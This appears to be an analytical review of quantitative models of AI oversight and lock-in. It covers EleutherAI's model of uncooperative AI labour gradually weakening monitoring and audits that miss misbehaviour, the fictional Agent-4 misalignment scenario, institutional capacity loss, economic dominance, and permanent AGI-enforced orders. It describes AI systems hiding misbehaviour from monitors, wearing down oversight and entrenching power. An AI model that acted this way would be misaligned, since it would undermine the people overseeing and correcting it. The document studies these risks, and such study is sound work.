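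Part of the false alarm problem comes from how EleutherAI set the threshold. Every sampled run starts with uncooperative behaviour in 5 percent of tasks, but audits catch between 30 and 90 percent of it, depending on the run. Audits therefore find misbehaviour in 1.5 to 4.5 percent of tasks at the start, and most runs begin above the 2.5 percent threshold. An alarm that measured each run against its own starting level would not go off just because audits were good at catching misbehaviour.

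Observed misbehaviour works as a signal only because misbehaviour weakens monitoring gradually. New uncooperative labour has to operate for a while before it can weaken oversight, so audits can catch some of it first. In the central run, audits would find misbehaviour in 4 to 5 percent of tasks by the time the true share reached 10 percent.

A low measured rate of misbehaviour proves much less than a high one. For every good run, EleutherAI found a bad run whose observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, likewise concludes that passing a safety evaluation can't certify that such a system is safe. A single rate also combines very different kinds of misbehaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) therefore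 uses 13 indicators and examines which combinations suggest that loss of control is approaching, rather than isolated failures.

Developers could learn more about how much misbehaviour their audits miss by auditing old AI models again with new tools. Suppose today's audit of a model finds misbehaviour in 2.5 percent of its tasks, and later audits find more until the figure levels off at 8 percent. Today's audit would then have caught 31 percent of the misbehaviour, below the 50 percent in the central estimate. Developers would need to keep old models, audit tools and records of the work the models did. Re-auditing also takes time, though EleutherAI doesn't estimate how much. It suggests, among other things, using older, better understood systems to build new AI, so that the audits have time to catch up.

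### Checking the model against evidence

EleutherAI's one tested prediction is that newer audit tools find more misbehaviour in the same AI model. It mostly held up in Anthropic's reports, but the test was weak. The AI models that judge the results changed along with the audit tool, so later audits might have scored the same behaviour more strictly. The scores also came from bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The data already existed when Johnston made the comparison, so the post calls it a "postdiction".

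A more demanding prediction is that observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of the work, probably alongside findings that misbehaviour spreads between systems. In the OpenAI figures that EleutherAI cites, the share of responses that monitors flagged as deceptive has so far fallen, from about 4.8 percent to 1.6 percent in a later model. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people still do most of the work. But the prediction also assumes that safety effort stays the same. Unless somebody measures that effort, a defender of the theoretical model could always credit better safety work if misbehaviour never rises.

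EleutherAI also compares the model with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with one ending in which the race continues and another in which development slows down. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company in the slowdown ending shuts down its most capable system, Agent-4, after learning that it is misaligned. In the scenario, serious misalignment appears quite suddenly with Agent-4. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, so nearly all the effort to build cooperative AI fails.

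After the jump, observed misbehaviour visibly rises and then falls, because the new uncooperative labour needs time to weaken monitoring. EleutherAI also constructed a gradual path to the same near-total takeover that gives no obvious warning. But that path fits today's data only if the uncooperative share is already close to 40 percent and audits catch about 7 percent of misbehaviour, far below the 30 percent that EleutherAI considers the plausible minimum.

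At a leakage of 0.9, monitoring and repair must both become 30 times as productive, relative to AI growth, to keep the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. In the scenario, the company slows AI progress about tenfold and, by EleutherAI's estimate, puts about ten times as much into safety. If the benefit of extra safety work grows with its square root, the combined effect is $10 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 32. EleutherAI calls the agreement with the model's figure of 30 surprising, but warns that a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different answer and that nothing in the scenario supports one value over another. The comparison helps show the leakage assumed in the scenario, but it can't confirm the model because the scenario is fictional.

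### No single moment of handover

Oversight has to keep working through many generations of AI, because the rates that decide the outcome in this model operate before parity and continue long afterwards. Nothing special happens at parity or at any other point. EleutherAI therefore argues against the goal of reaching some handover "in good shape", even though people often imagine a moment when they hand AI development over to AI systems and have to hope that those systems are trustworthy.

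This smoothness comes partly from holding the rates constant, and a sudden jump in leakage would make failure abrupt. But the case for repeated checks doesn't depend on smooth change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a system helps to choose its successors, developers have to recheck earlier safety guarantees whenever that system changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly proposes judging safety over whole lineages of systems.

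A larger weakness for studying governance is that policy in the model never responds to events. Developers devote the same share of effort to monitoring when audits find misbehaviour in 20 percent of tasks as when they find it in 2 percent. Real companies sometimes respond, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026, and an earlier section described models in which regulation responds to harm. EleutherAI's forecast therefore describes what happens if nobody changes policy. Taken at face value, it supports roughly tripling investment in safety. EleutherAI is more confident in a second recommendation, that industry and governments should be able to respond quickly and forcefully to warning signs, because it depends less on the exact numbers.

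The model can't show how long a response can be delayed and still work. In the central equations, tripling monitoring brings the uncooperative share back to about 10 percent even after it has settled at 25 percent. EleutherAI doesn't trust the equations when the uncooperative share is that high, because uncooperative systems might actively fight the cooperative ones, and the cooperative ones might be unable to suppress them. The model also assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for misbehaviour, so it understates the downsides of strict control.

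A temporary effort doesn't help for long in this model. Developers have to keep renewing their stock of fixes, because its size relative to AI labour halves each time AI labour doubles. If monitoring triples for a year and then returns to its old level, the central run still ends near 25 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety knowledge normally lasts, so a year of early research protects every later system.

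Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of natural selection. In their model, helping people uses resources that an AI system could have used to copy itself. People can offset this disadvantage by restricting the copying of other systems. Once the restrictions end, helpful behaviour gradually declines unless people continue to reward it, for example by repairing helpful systems first after a failure. Such rewards work only while AI systems still need people's help.

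## How models produce irreversible outcomes

In EleutherAI's central equations, developers can still reduce the uncooperative share after it has levelled off. Other modellers report outcomes that nobody in the simulated world can reverse. These outcomes arise in one of four ways: an absorbing state, two stable states separated by a threshold, a stock that runs down and doesn't recover, or a self-reinforcing lead. In each case, whether the outcome is permanent depends on the modeller's assumptions about how it could be reversed.

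### Four ways to make an outcome permanent

An absorbing state is permanent because the modeller sets the chance of leaving it to zero. That assumption is right for extinction, but a political order might end. Suppose a world has a 1 percent chance each year of falling under a global dictatorship. If a dictatorship can never end, the world has a 63 percent chance of being under one after a century, and that chance approaches 100 percent over time. If it instead has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, the chance after a century is 43 percent and never rises above 50 percent.

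A model with two stable states has no such rule, but the world can still get stuck. Let $x$ be the share of its decisions that a government leaves to AI, and $p$ the pressure to leave more, for example from rivals that decide faster. Officials take decisions back in proportion to the share they have given away:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p + g - x.$$

Time is in years. The term $g$ is zero when $x$, the share of decisions left to AI, is at most 0.5, and 0.4 when $x is higher, because officials have by then lost the skills to decide without AI. If $p$ is 0.2, a government that starts with $x$ at or below 0.5 ends up leaving 20 percent of its decisions to AI, and one that starts above 0.5 ends up leaving 60 percent. A long-run state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it.

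Suppose the government is at 20 percent when a crisis raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.55. The share passes one half after just under two years. If the crisis ends before then, the share falls back to 20 percent, but if it ends later, the share settles at 60 percent even though $p$ returns to 0.2. Physicists call this effect, in which removing the cause no longer restores the old state, hysteresis. The share can still drop back under one half if $p$ falls below 0.1 for long enough, and it then stays low even after $p$ returns to 0.2.

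A stock such as expertise or public trust can run down even if the model has no threshold. If the equation contains only losses, the stock falls toward zero from any starting level. At a loss of 5 percent a year, 60 percent remains after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. If people also rebuild 1 percent of the missing stock each year, it levels off at about 17 percent of its full level.

If a lead grows in proportion to its size, it grows without limit, and its starting size affects only when it reaches a given level. If the growth rate turns negative, the lead shrinks, however large it has become. Such a lead is therefore permanent only if nobody can change the growth rate.

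### Coexistence, domination and lock-in

The simulation in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (April 2026) has two or more stable states. It tracks four quantities: human well-being, AI development, the strength and legitimacy of governance, and conflict. In the model, people and AI benefit each other, and governance reduces conflict.

| World | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict burden | Recovery time |
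|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| Ungoverned | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Over-governed | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

The coexistence index is high when human welfare, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low. The domination index measures AI's advantage relative to human welfare and governance, and the conflict burden is the average level of conflict over time. Recovery time is how long the society takes to get close to its earlier level of coexistence after a shock, measured in the model's time units. The author describes the indices in words instead of formulas, so readers can't tell how much weight each component has.

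The choice of ingredients explains some of the ranking. Governance itself counts towards coexistence, so an ungoverned world is at a disadvantage. If the index were a simple average of the four ingredients, with conflict reversed, a world without governance could score at most 0.75. AI development also counts as a benefit, so a society that deliberately holds AI back loses points even if its people do well.

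The runs that end in AI domination have an average coexistence index of 0.513, which is higher than the score of the over-governed world, where AI does not dominate anyone. A reader who mainly fears domination would rank the over-governed world higher.

Recovery times can also mislead, because a short one shows that a state is stable even if that state is bad. In separate shock tests, the governed world recovered within 4.0 to 7.4 time units, much faster than the 23.2 in the table. The ungoverned world also returned quickly to its usual poor condition. The over-governed world took 85 units to recover from a shock to governance.

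The model was run from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance to map its basins of attraction, the sets of starting conditions that lead to each outcome. Of these combinations, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7.0 percent to "low-benefit lock-in", a stable state in which people and AI gain little from each other. The initial level of AI development mattered most. When it was low or moderate, the society reached coexistence from most initial levels of governance. When it was high, AI came to dominate. Lock-in occurred in a narrow band of starting conditions between those that led to coexistence and those that led to AI domination.

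As with Monte Carlo runs, these percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on which starting points the author chose.

A version of the paper's general equation with a single variable shows where the separate outcomes come from:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b - ax - \nu x^3.$$

Here $b$ is outside support, and the cubic term prevents unlimited growth. Self-regulation, governance and penalties on conflict raise $a$, while the benefits people and AI give each other lower it. With $b = 0$ and $\nu = 1$, every starting point leads to 0 if $a = 1$. If $a = -1$, there are two stable states, at −1 and 1, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches.

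The paper proves a general version of the first case. If the restraining forces outweigh the mutual reinforcement, there is only one equilibrium and the society always reaches it. But the map shows three outcomes, so this condition can't hold in the simulation that produced it. The lock-in therefore comes from choosing parameters outside the range that the proof covers.

The same proof suggests that enough additional governance would remove the lock-in by leaving a single equilibrium. Even a society under AI domination would then move towards it, assuming that somebody there could still strengthen governance. The single equilibrium might also be a poor one. With $b$ at 1 and no cubic term, $x$ settles at $1/a$, so quadrupling the restraint $a$ cuts $x$ to a quarter of its value.

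The general equation also rules out one route to disaster, a race that leaves every participant worse off, as in the racing models. It makes society move in whatever direction raises an overall score for safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and development, minus conflict, so this score can never fall.

### Institutions that lose the capacity to govern

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a slower loss of control. After AGI arrives, governments keep responding to whichever crisis is most visible. They delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. Their experts leave or lose their skills, which makes further delegation look sensible. Elections and budgets continue, but people can no longer contest what the AI systems recommend.

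Let $C_t$ be the human capacity to contest and change AI decisions in year $t$. Sahoo assumes that

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the share of decisions left to AI and $U_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. In the main scenario, $\delta$ is 0.08 and $\alpha$ is 0.09. With full delegation and no use of the remaining capacity, 17 percent of it disappears every year. About 6 percent is left after 15 years and 2 percent after 20.

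Sahoo reports a point of no return after 15 to 20 years in this scenario, after 40 to 50 years with the slowest erosion tested, and after 8 to 12 years with the fastest. The paper presents the threshold as a robust finding because it appears in all three settings, but no term in the equation raises capacity. At any steady rate of loss, capacity eventually falls below any threshold, so changing the rates could change only when this happens.

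The paper also claims that the system has two stable states, and that a society with high capacity stays in the better one. The published equation doesn't support this, because even in the best case, with no delegation and all capacity in use, $C$ only stays constant. If a budget crisis destroyed a tenth of the capacity, the loss would be permanent.

Sahoo argues that the threshold is irreversible because, below it, rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with highly efficient AI systems, and rational institutions wouldn't pay for it. That could well happen, but it is a claim about future budgets that isn't part of the equation and that the simulation doesn't test.

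Suppose instead that governments rebuild a fraction $r$ of the missing capacity each year. Even with full delegation, capacity then levels off at

$$\frac{r}{r + 0.17}.$$

Keeping capacity above 5 percent of its original level requires an $r of 0.9 percent a year, so a very small recovery term could remove a threshold at that level. Keeping half the original capacity requires 17 percent a year, which would be a serious programme of hiring and training. In this model, avoiding total collapse is therefore much easier than keeping institutions strong enough to govern.

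Sahoo simulates a set of reforms that lets capacity recover, including protected budgets for long-term prevention, some decisions reserved for human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers that stop economic power from buying political influence. The published equation can't produce a recovery, so this simulation must have used something beyond it. Milder measures, such as a public register for challenging AI decisions, only delay the threshold. With them, it comes at 25 to 35 years according to the main text, but at about 25 in an appendix chart.

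The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo bases them on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, most of which are not about AI in government. One source for the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, does not appear from its title to support that claim.

The main historical test uses the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending. Those percentages imply a total of about $175 billion, but the federal budget runs to trillions, so they can only refer to a small selection of programmes. Even for those programmes, seventeen years of low spending doesn't show that Congress had become unable to raise it.

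### A trap for research and a trap for policy

*Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026) models research, includes a way to rebuild lost capacity, and examines when that mechanism becomes too weak. The model divides knowledge into frontier knowledge, which is new, and derivative knowledge, which recombines existing material and includes text written by AI. Data quality, $Q$, is the frontier share of total knowledge.

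In the main simulation, $Q$ starts at 0.85 and the productivity of frontier research is proportional to $Q^2$. If $Q$ falls to 0.65, productivity drops from 72 to 42 percent of its maximum. AI helps derivative work more than frontier work, and derivative output helps train more capable AI. Without any policy, the derivative share keeps growing until frontier knowledge begins to shrink. Nguyen calls this the *derivative trap*.

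Governments could prevent it by screening the material and certifying what is really new. To do that, they need what Nguyen calls *epistemic capital*, the ability to tell frontier from derivative work, which comes from things like peer review, shared benchmarks and detection tools. The public part of this stock, $E$, starts at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's parameter values, it follows

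$$\frac{dE}{dt} = 0.10\,\sqrt{\ell}\;Q^{1.5} - \bigl(0.03 + 0.05(1-Q)\bigr)E,$$

where $\ell$ is the share of all labour that goes into public evaluation. As data quality falls, new evaluators learn less because they train on worse material, and the existing ones have more derivative work to deal with.

The *governance trap* begins when epistemic capital is so low that even full screening can't stop the decline in data quality. In the main simulation this happens after 15.1 years, and the derivative trap follows after 24.0 years. For almost nine years, frontier knowledge still grows even though screening can no longer prevent its eventual decline. Official statistics barely show the problem because poor evaluators mistake derivative work for new work. When the derivative trap begins, measured frontier growth is 2.7 percent a year, while true growth is about −1 percent.

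The dates depend on an assumption much like Sahoo's, that each firm leaves public evaluation to others. Without government action, $\ell$ is therefore zero and public epistemic capital can only fall. The order of the traps depends largely on derivative material wearing out the evaluators. Without that effect, the governance trap would begin after 22.9 years, only about a year before the other trap.

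Nguyen also offers a proof that once both traps have closed, no feasible policy can restore epistemic capital to the level needed for screening. The proof requires the exponent on $Q$ in the first term of the equation to exceed a minimum. The paper gives this minimum as about 0.73, well below the 1.5 used in the main simulation, but that figure doesn't appear to follow from the published parameter values.

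At a $Q$ of 0.65, about the highest level at which Nguyen expects the derivative trap to begin, putting all labour into evaluation would add 0.052 a year to the stock. The stock can't exceed 1, so it would lose at most 0.0475 a year, and this effort would therefore rebuild it.

No country would put everyone to work on evaluation, but a much smaller share of labour would stop the decline. If the stock had fallen to 0.35, half its starting level, about 10 percent of all labour would keep it there. Holding it at 0.70 from the beginning would take about 11 percent. Recovery gets harder as data quality falls further. At a $Q$ of 0.3, even all labour could sustain a stock of only about 0.25.

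Other changes would weaken or remove the traps. Nguyen accepts that a country might import benchmarks and detection tools from places that had maintained their own evaluation, which would make escape possible again. The derivative trap also disappears if researchers can rely enough on sources outside the shared stock of knowledge, such as direct observation and conversation. The main simulation gives these sources no weight. At its starting values, they would need to supply only about 8 percent of maximum productivity to remove the trap, although this requirement changes over time.

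The feedback between derivative work and AI depends on AI being worse at original research than at recombination. If AI helped original research at least as much as derivative work, data quality would rise by itself. Modelers who simulate several decades therefore need a reason to assume that this weakness will last.

An irreversible outcome also need not be a catastrophe. In Nguyen's main simulation, failing to act costs society the equivalent of 6.8 percent of consumption, a large economic loss but far less severe than extinction or permanent loss of human control. The result matters more for the timing of policy. Governments must build up evaluation before screening can work, and research subsidies help only once screening is in place. Each year of delay costs about 0.3 percent of consumption before the governance trap begins and about 0.5 percent afterwards.

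### When a lead in AI becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses the RAND model of competing blocs to study self-reinforcing leads, and examines when a temporary lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. The model's variables are the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, use and hardware, and also in capital when investment responds slowly. Together these determine the income gap. All gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

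If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps in quality, $x$, and use, $z$, follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z.$$

A negative $\lambda$ means that the follower catches up, for example by copying. The leader learns from using its AI at a rate $\beta$, and better AI leads to wider use at a rate $\rho$. Both gaps close if $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative and

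$$\lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho.$$

Suppose both values of $\lambda$ are −0.2, so each gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, it eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, even though the follower is good at copying and AI doesn't improve itself. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The other route to dominance is a positive $\lambda_x$, which means that better AI speeds up further AI development.

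Sytsma distinguishes four regimes by the speed of investment and the supply of hardware.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The feedback between quality and use decides whether the lead grows | The lead grows if the leader's income expands its hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly | Income, hardware, use and quality can gradually reinforce one another |

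Scarce hardware can protect the follower. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, every $\lambda$ is −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware, that lead would eventually grow by about 13 percent a year. With scarce hardware and fast investment, it grows only if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu),$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the catch-up rate for hardware and $\mu$ is how strongly a higher income leads to more hardware. In this case $\mu$ is 0.05, so the left side is 0.010 and the right side 0.015, and the lead shrinks. A leader that put twice as much of its extra income into chips and data centres would reverse the result.

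Since nobody has measured most of these rates for AGI, Sytsma ran thousands of Monte Carlo simulations, each covering twenty years. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drew the other values from wide ranges. In one broad group of runs, copying and other equalising forces eroded the lead, while in the other even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, for which Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap as a marker. Sytsma therefore calls decisive advantage "a robust structural possibility but not an inevitability".

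The follower did much better when it acted while the gap was small. It could often delay or prevent dominance from a flywheel or reinvested income, but it had little success once self-improving AI had created a large gap.

A high frequency of growing leads would mostly reflect Sytsma's parameter ranges. Sytsma draws $\lambda_x$ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5 percent of draws, and in those draws the lead grows in the long run under all four regimes. If hardware is plentiful, the ranges for $\lambda_z$, $\beta$ and $\rho$ mean that the lead shrinks in only about 14 percent of the draws with negative $\lambda_x$, or about 5 percent of all draws. Scarce hardware makes convergence more common, and a slowly growing lead may not become a hundredfold gap within twenty years.

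Sytsma also bases the upper limit of 0.50 on the assumptions that automated AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after the follower's copying. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.21 and $\lambda_x$ would be positive in 41 percent of draws.

The model does show when a lead will grow, but the lead grows without limit because the model keeps the rates constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop at a large but finite size. Suppose a lead $g$, measured as the natural log of the ratio between leader and follower, grows by 10 percent a year while catch-up removes $0.02g^2$. The lead then levels off at 5, which is still a ratio of about 150 to 1. If catch-up removes $0.1g^2$, the lead levels off at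 1, or about 2.7 to 1. This catch-up term always limits the gap, but it prevents dominance only if it is strong enough.

Even without such a term, the equations contain no point of no return. If a change in policy or technology made the logarithmic income gap halve every five years, a hundredfold lead would shrink to a twofold one in about 14 years. Sytsma treats the gap as permanent because of a further claim, that a follower far behind would be too poor to bring about such a change. This is plausible for a country on its own, but the follower might find allies or steal the technology, and the leader might decide to share it.

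Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably, and does not model misuse or loss of control. In this model, a growing gap gives the leader the capacity to dominate, but the equations do not cover the political question of whether its government would use that capacity.

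## How long a locked-in order could last, and whether it would be bad

Sytsma's simulations of competing blocs cover twenty years, and most other simulations of AI governance stop within a few decades. Researchers have relied on verbal arguments and very simple models to judge whether a political order could last for thousands or millions of years.

### The case that an order could last indefinitely

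Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). The philosopher William MacAskill considers that paper the best discussion of the subject he knows, and he restates and extends its argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a hegemon (a country, company or alliance with no military equal) that wants to make a constitution permanent. The argument has four premises.

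AGI makes it possible to store values exactly. People who inherit a written constitution disagree about its meaning, and they can't ask the dead authors. The hegemon could instead train an AGI that understands the constitution as intended, then save its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Computers can copy such a file without error. Suppose the hegemon keeps copies at five sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of destruction every year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. But if the original contains a mistake, every copy will contain it too.

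The argument also depends on AI systems that enforce the stored values. The AGI could govern directly, or the hegemon could build all police and military AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. These systems would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones. Enforcers that learn on the job might gradually change their goals, so the hegemon would periodically reload the original AGI to check the enforcers. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

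Human rulers have always died without full control over what their successors wanted, but an AGI doesn't age. MacAskill thinks human rulers might escape death too, and asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers who accepted death could still design the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of people, to share their values.

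Finally, no outside rival can overthrow the order. A global hegemon has no outside rivals by definition, but MacAskill argues that lock-in doesn't require a single world power. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could hold their territory indefinitely. Two countries could also sign a treaty that both countries' AI systems enforce, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them.

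These premises concern what would be technically possible, and the one about enforcement looks like the hardest to meet. It assumes that the hegemon can give an AGI exactly the values it wants and can tell whether later systems still have them. Developers face the same problem in EleutherAI's model, where even a modest failure rate leaves a quarter of AI labour uncooperative. Failure wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in, however, because the AGI might enforce its own mistaken version of the constitution just as permanently.

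### Persistent path-dependence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply, so a locked-in world can still change. Riedel had earlier proposed a narrower definition, which *What is lock in* describes as a single supreme AGI decision-maker whose values never change.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave. Rulers might be able to change their society but never want to. A world led by the United States after AGI and one led by China might also both change enormously, yet have different long-run prospects from the start. He needs to show that an event could easily have gone another way, that its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and that they predictably make that future better or worse.

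This makes his claim easier to satisfy than the eternal constitution story. For example, if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely, even if nobody planned a permanent order. The rule for dividing them up, whether first come, first served or an auction, would then shape the distribution of power for as long as civilization lasts.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, by about 18 percent. So on his view, much of the long-run future would still be undecided in 2100. He gives no calculation for the figure, which is best read as his judgment.

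He also argues that rulers don't need to start with the technology for permanent control. A world government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a government has any chance of lasting forever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years. If the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in every period, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has an 81 percent chance of never falling. MacAskill gives reasons to expect rulers to become more secure, such as better surveillance and forecasting, but they don't show that the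 risk would decline this fast.

### Drift, shocks and the historical record

A stored AGI would still have to interpret the constitution. After a thousand years, it would face inventions and conflicts that the drafters never imagined, and several answers might fit their intentions equally well. If the enforcers can't learn, they will probably become worse at dealing with new conditions. If they can, the stored AGI will have to judge systems that know far more than it does. Comparing weights would show that a system had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

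The hegemon may also be divided. Members of an alliance would have to agree on the constitution before the AGI could enforce it, and each would have reason to fear that another had built in an advantage for itself. MacAskill accepts that even a sole dictator could reflect on his values or give up power, but thinks this unlikely because a dictator would face no pressure to listen to his critics. A ruler who could edit his own mind might also make his convictions unshakeable.

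Shocks that its planners did not foresee could also threaten a locked-in order. In a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney cites evidence that forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead, and notes that tiny differences in a complex system's starting conditions can lead to very different results. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast much better than people, but in such a system better data may not extend forecasts by much. If forecasting errors doubled every year, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten years.

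An order can survive a shock it didn't foresee, though, if it can repair the damage, and backups would help. MacAskill also expects new technology to stop bringing surprises once a civilization has invented nearly everything it can. An order that lasted until then would be safer, but it would first have to survive all the earlier inventions, and nobody knows how many there are.

Many regimes have failed to last. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which fell after twelve years. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for less than four. Mary I of England made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed it. MacAskill uses such rulers to show that people with power often try to entrench it or their ideology. Their attempts failed, but foreign armies ended the first two regimes and a succession reversed Mary's policy, and AGI might remove both dangers.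 The Soviet Union is a harder case for him because it broke up in 1991 without a foreign invasion, after its own leaders had loosened their control.

Some effects outlast the regimes that cause them. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The campaign killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The religion never returned, even after the medieval political order that destroyed it had ended.

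No institution is old enough to show whether an order could last a million years. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. If it had faced a 0.1 percent chance of being undone each year, it would have had a 79 percent chance of lasting this long. If the yearly chance had been one in a million, it would almost certainly have lasted. Its age is therefore only weak evidence that its expected lifetime is a million years rather than a thousand.

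### How random events undo a lasting state

The published version of Tarsney's paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), provides a way to work out how much these possibilities matter. Suppose someone brings about a state of the world that would not otherwise have existed. Random events, which Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events", may later erase the difference. If they occur at a constant yearly rate $r$, the chance that the difference still exists after $t$ years is

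$$e^{-rt},$$

and it lasts $1/r$ years on average.

| Yearly chance of being undone | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

An order with a 0.1 percent chance of being undone each year would look extremely stable to anyone living under it, but it would last only 1,000 years on average.

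The difference an action makes can also disappear while the order it created survives. Suppose a government adopts a good law meant to be permanent, with a 0.01 percent chance of repeal each year. Without the government's action, the country would have had a 0.2 percent chance each year of adopting the same law anyway. Either event would end the difference, so the yearly rates add up to 0.21 percent. The difference therefore lasts about 480 years on average, while the law lasts an average of 10,000.

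Even human extinction might not end civilization permanently. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if most other mammals survived. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If each has an independent 50 percent chance, there is only a 25 percent chance that neither happens. Models usually treat extinction as an absorbing state, so they may wrongly rule out a later nonhuman civilization.

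Tarsney's formula doesn't determine $r$. He thinks it is probably below 1 percent a year in the far future and could be many orders of magnitude lower. He suggests that $r$ may be higher for institutional reforms and changes in values than for efforts to prevent extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes or achieve them later. This is plausible for institutions that people run, but he supports it mainly by intuition, and the argument would be weaker if AGI enforced the institutions.

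Tarsney and MacAskill disagree mainly about the constant rate, because escape velocity requires the rate to fall as the order gets older. Tarsney kept the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to make the case for influencing the far future harder to establish. Like Thorstad, he doubts that anyone can count on the time of perils ending.

As in Ng's example of extinction risk, uncertainty about the rate makes very long durations more important. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an order's yearly probability of ending is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is one in a million. The average duration is then about 101,000 years, almost all of it from the less likely case. Therefore, a sceptic who thinks near-permanent orders are unlikely still has reason to care about them, unless the probability is tiny. Tarsney is uneasy about decisions that depend on minuscule probabilities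 of enormous outcomes.

### A low final risk under a bad order

The argument so far is mostly about how long an order lasts, rather than what it would be like to live in. A secure free society and a permanent tyranny could both reach a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. If the model counts only extinction as a catastrophe, their risk trajectories can be identical, in which case they score equally well on peak, final and total risk.

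A modeller can avoid this by counting permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, which Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows. But such a tyranny may be difficult to detect in a model. MacAskill argues that the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse it, because the rulers would have designed them to. Such a government might need no secret police, and an index based on public approval or the absence of conflict would rate it very highly.

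A locked-in order could be bad even without a dictator. A commenter on the forum post *Here Are The Pathways* imagines a world where human life is good but people permanently torture other sentient beings for slight convenience, like factory farming on a larger scale. The commenter also argues that concentrated power isn't always bad, because the AI in charge might have good values, while rival AI systems might commit atrocities against one another's supporters. The post's author agrees. MacAskill is more pessimistic about human dictators, because he thinks sadists and psychopaths are more likely than average people to win that much power.

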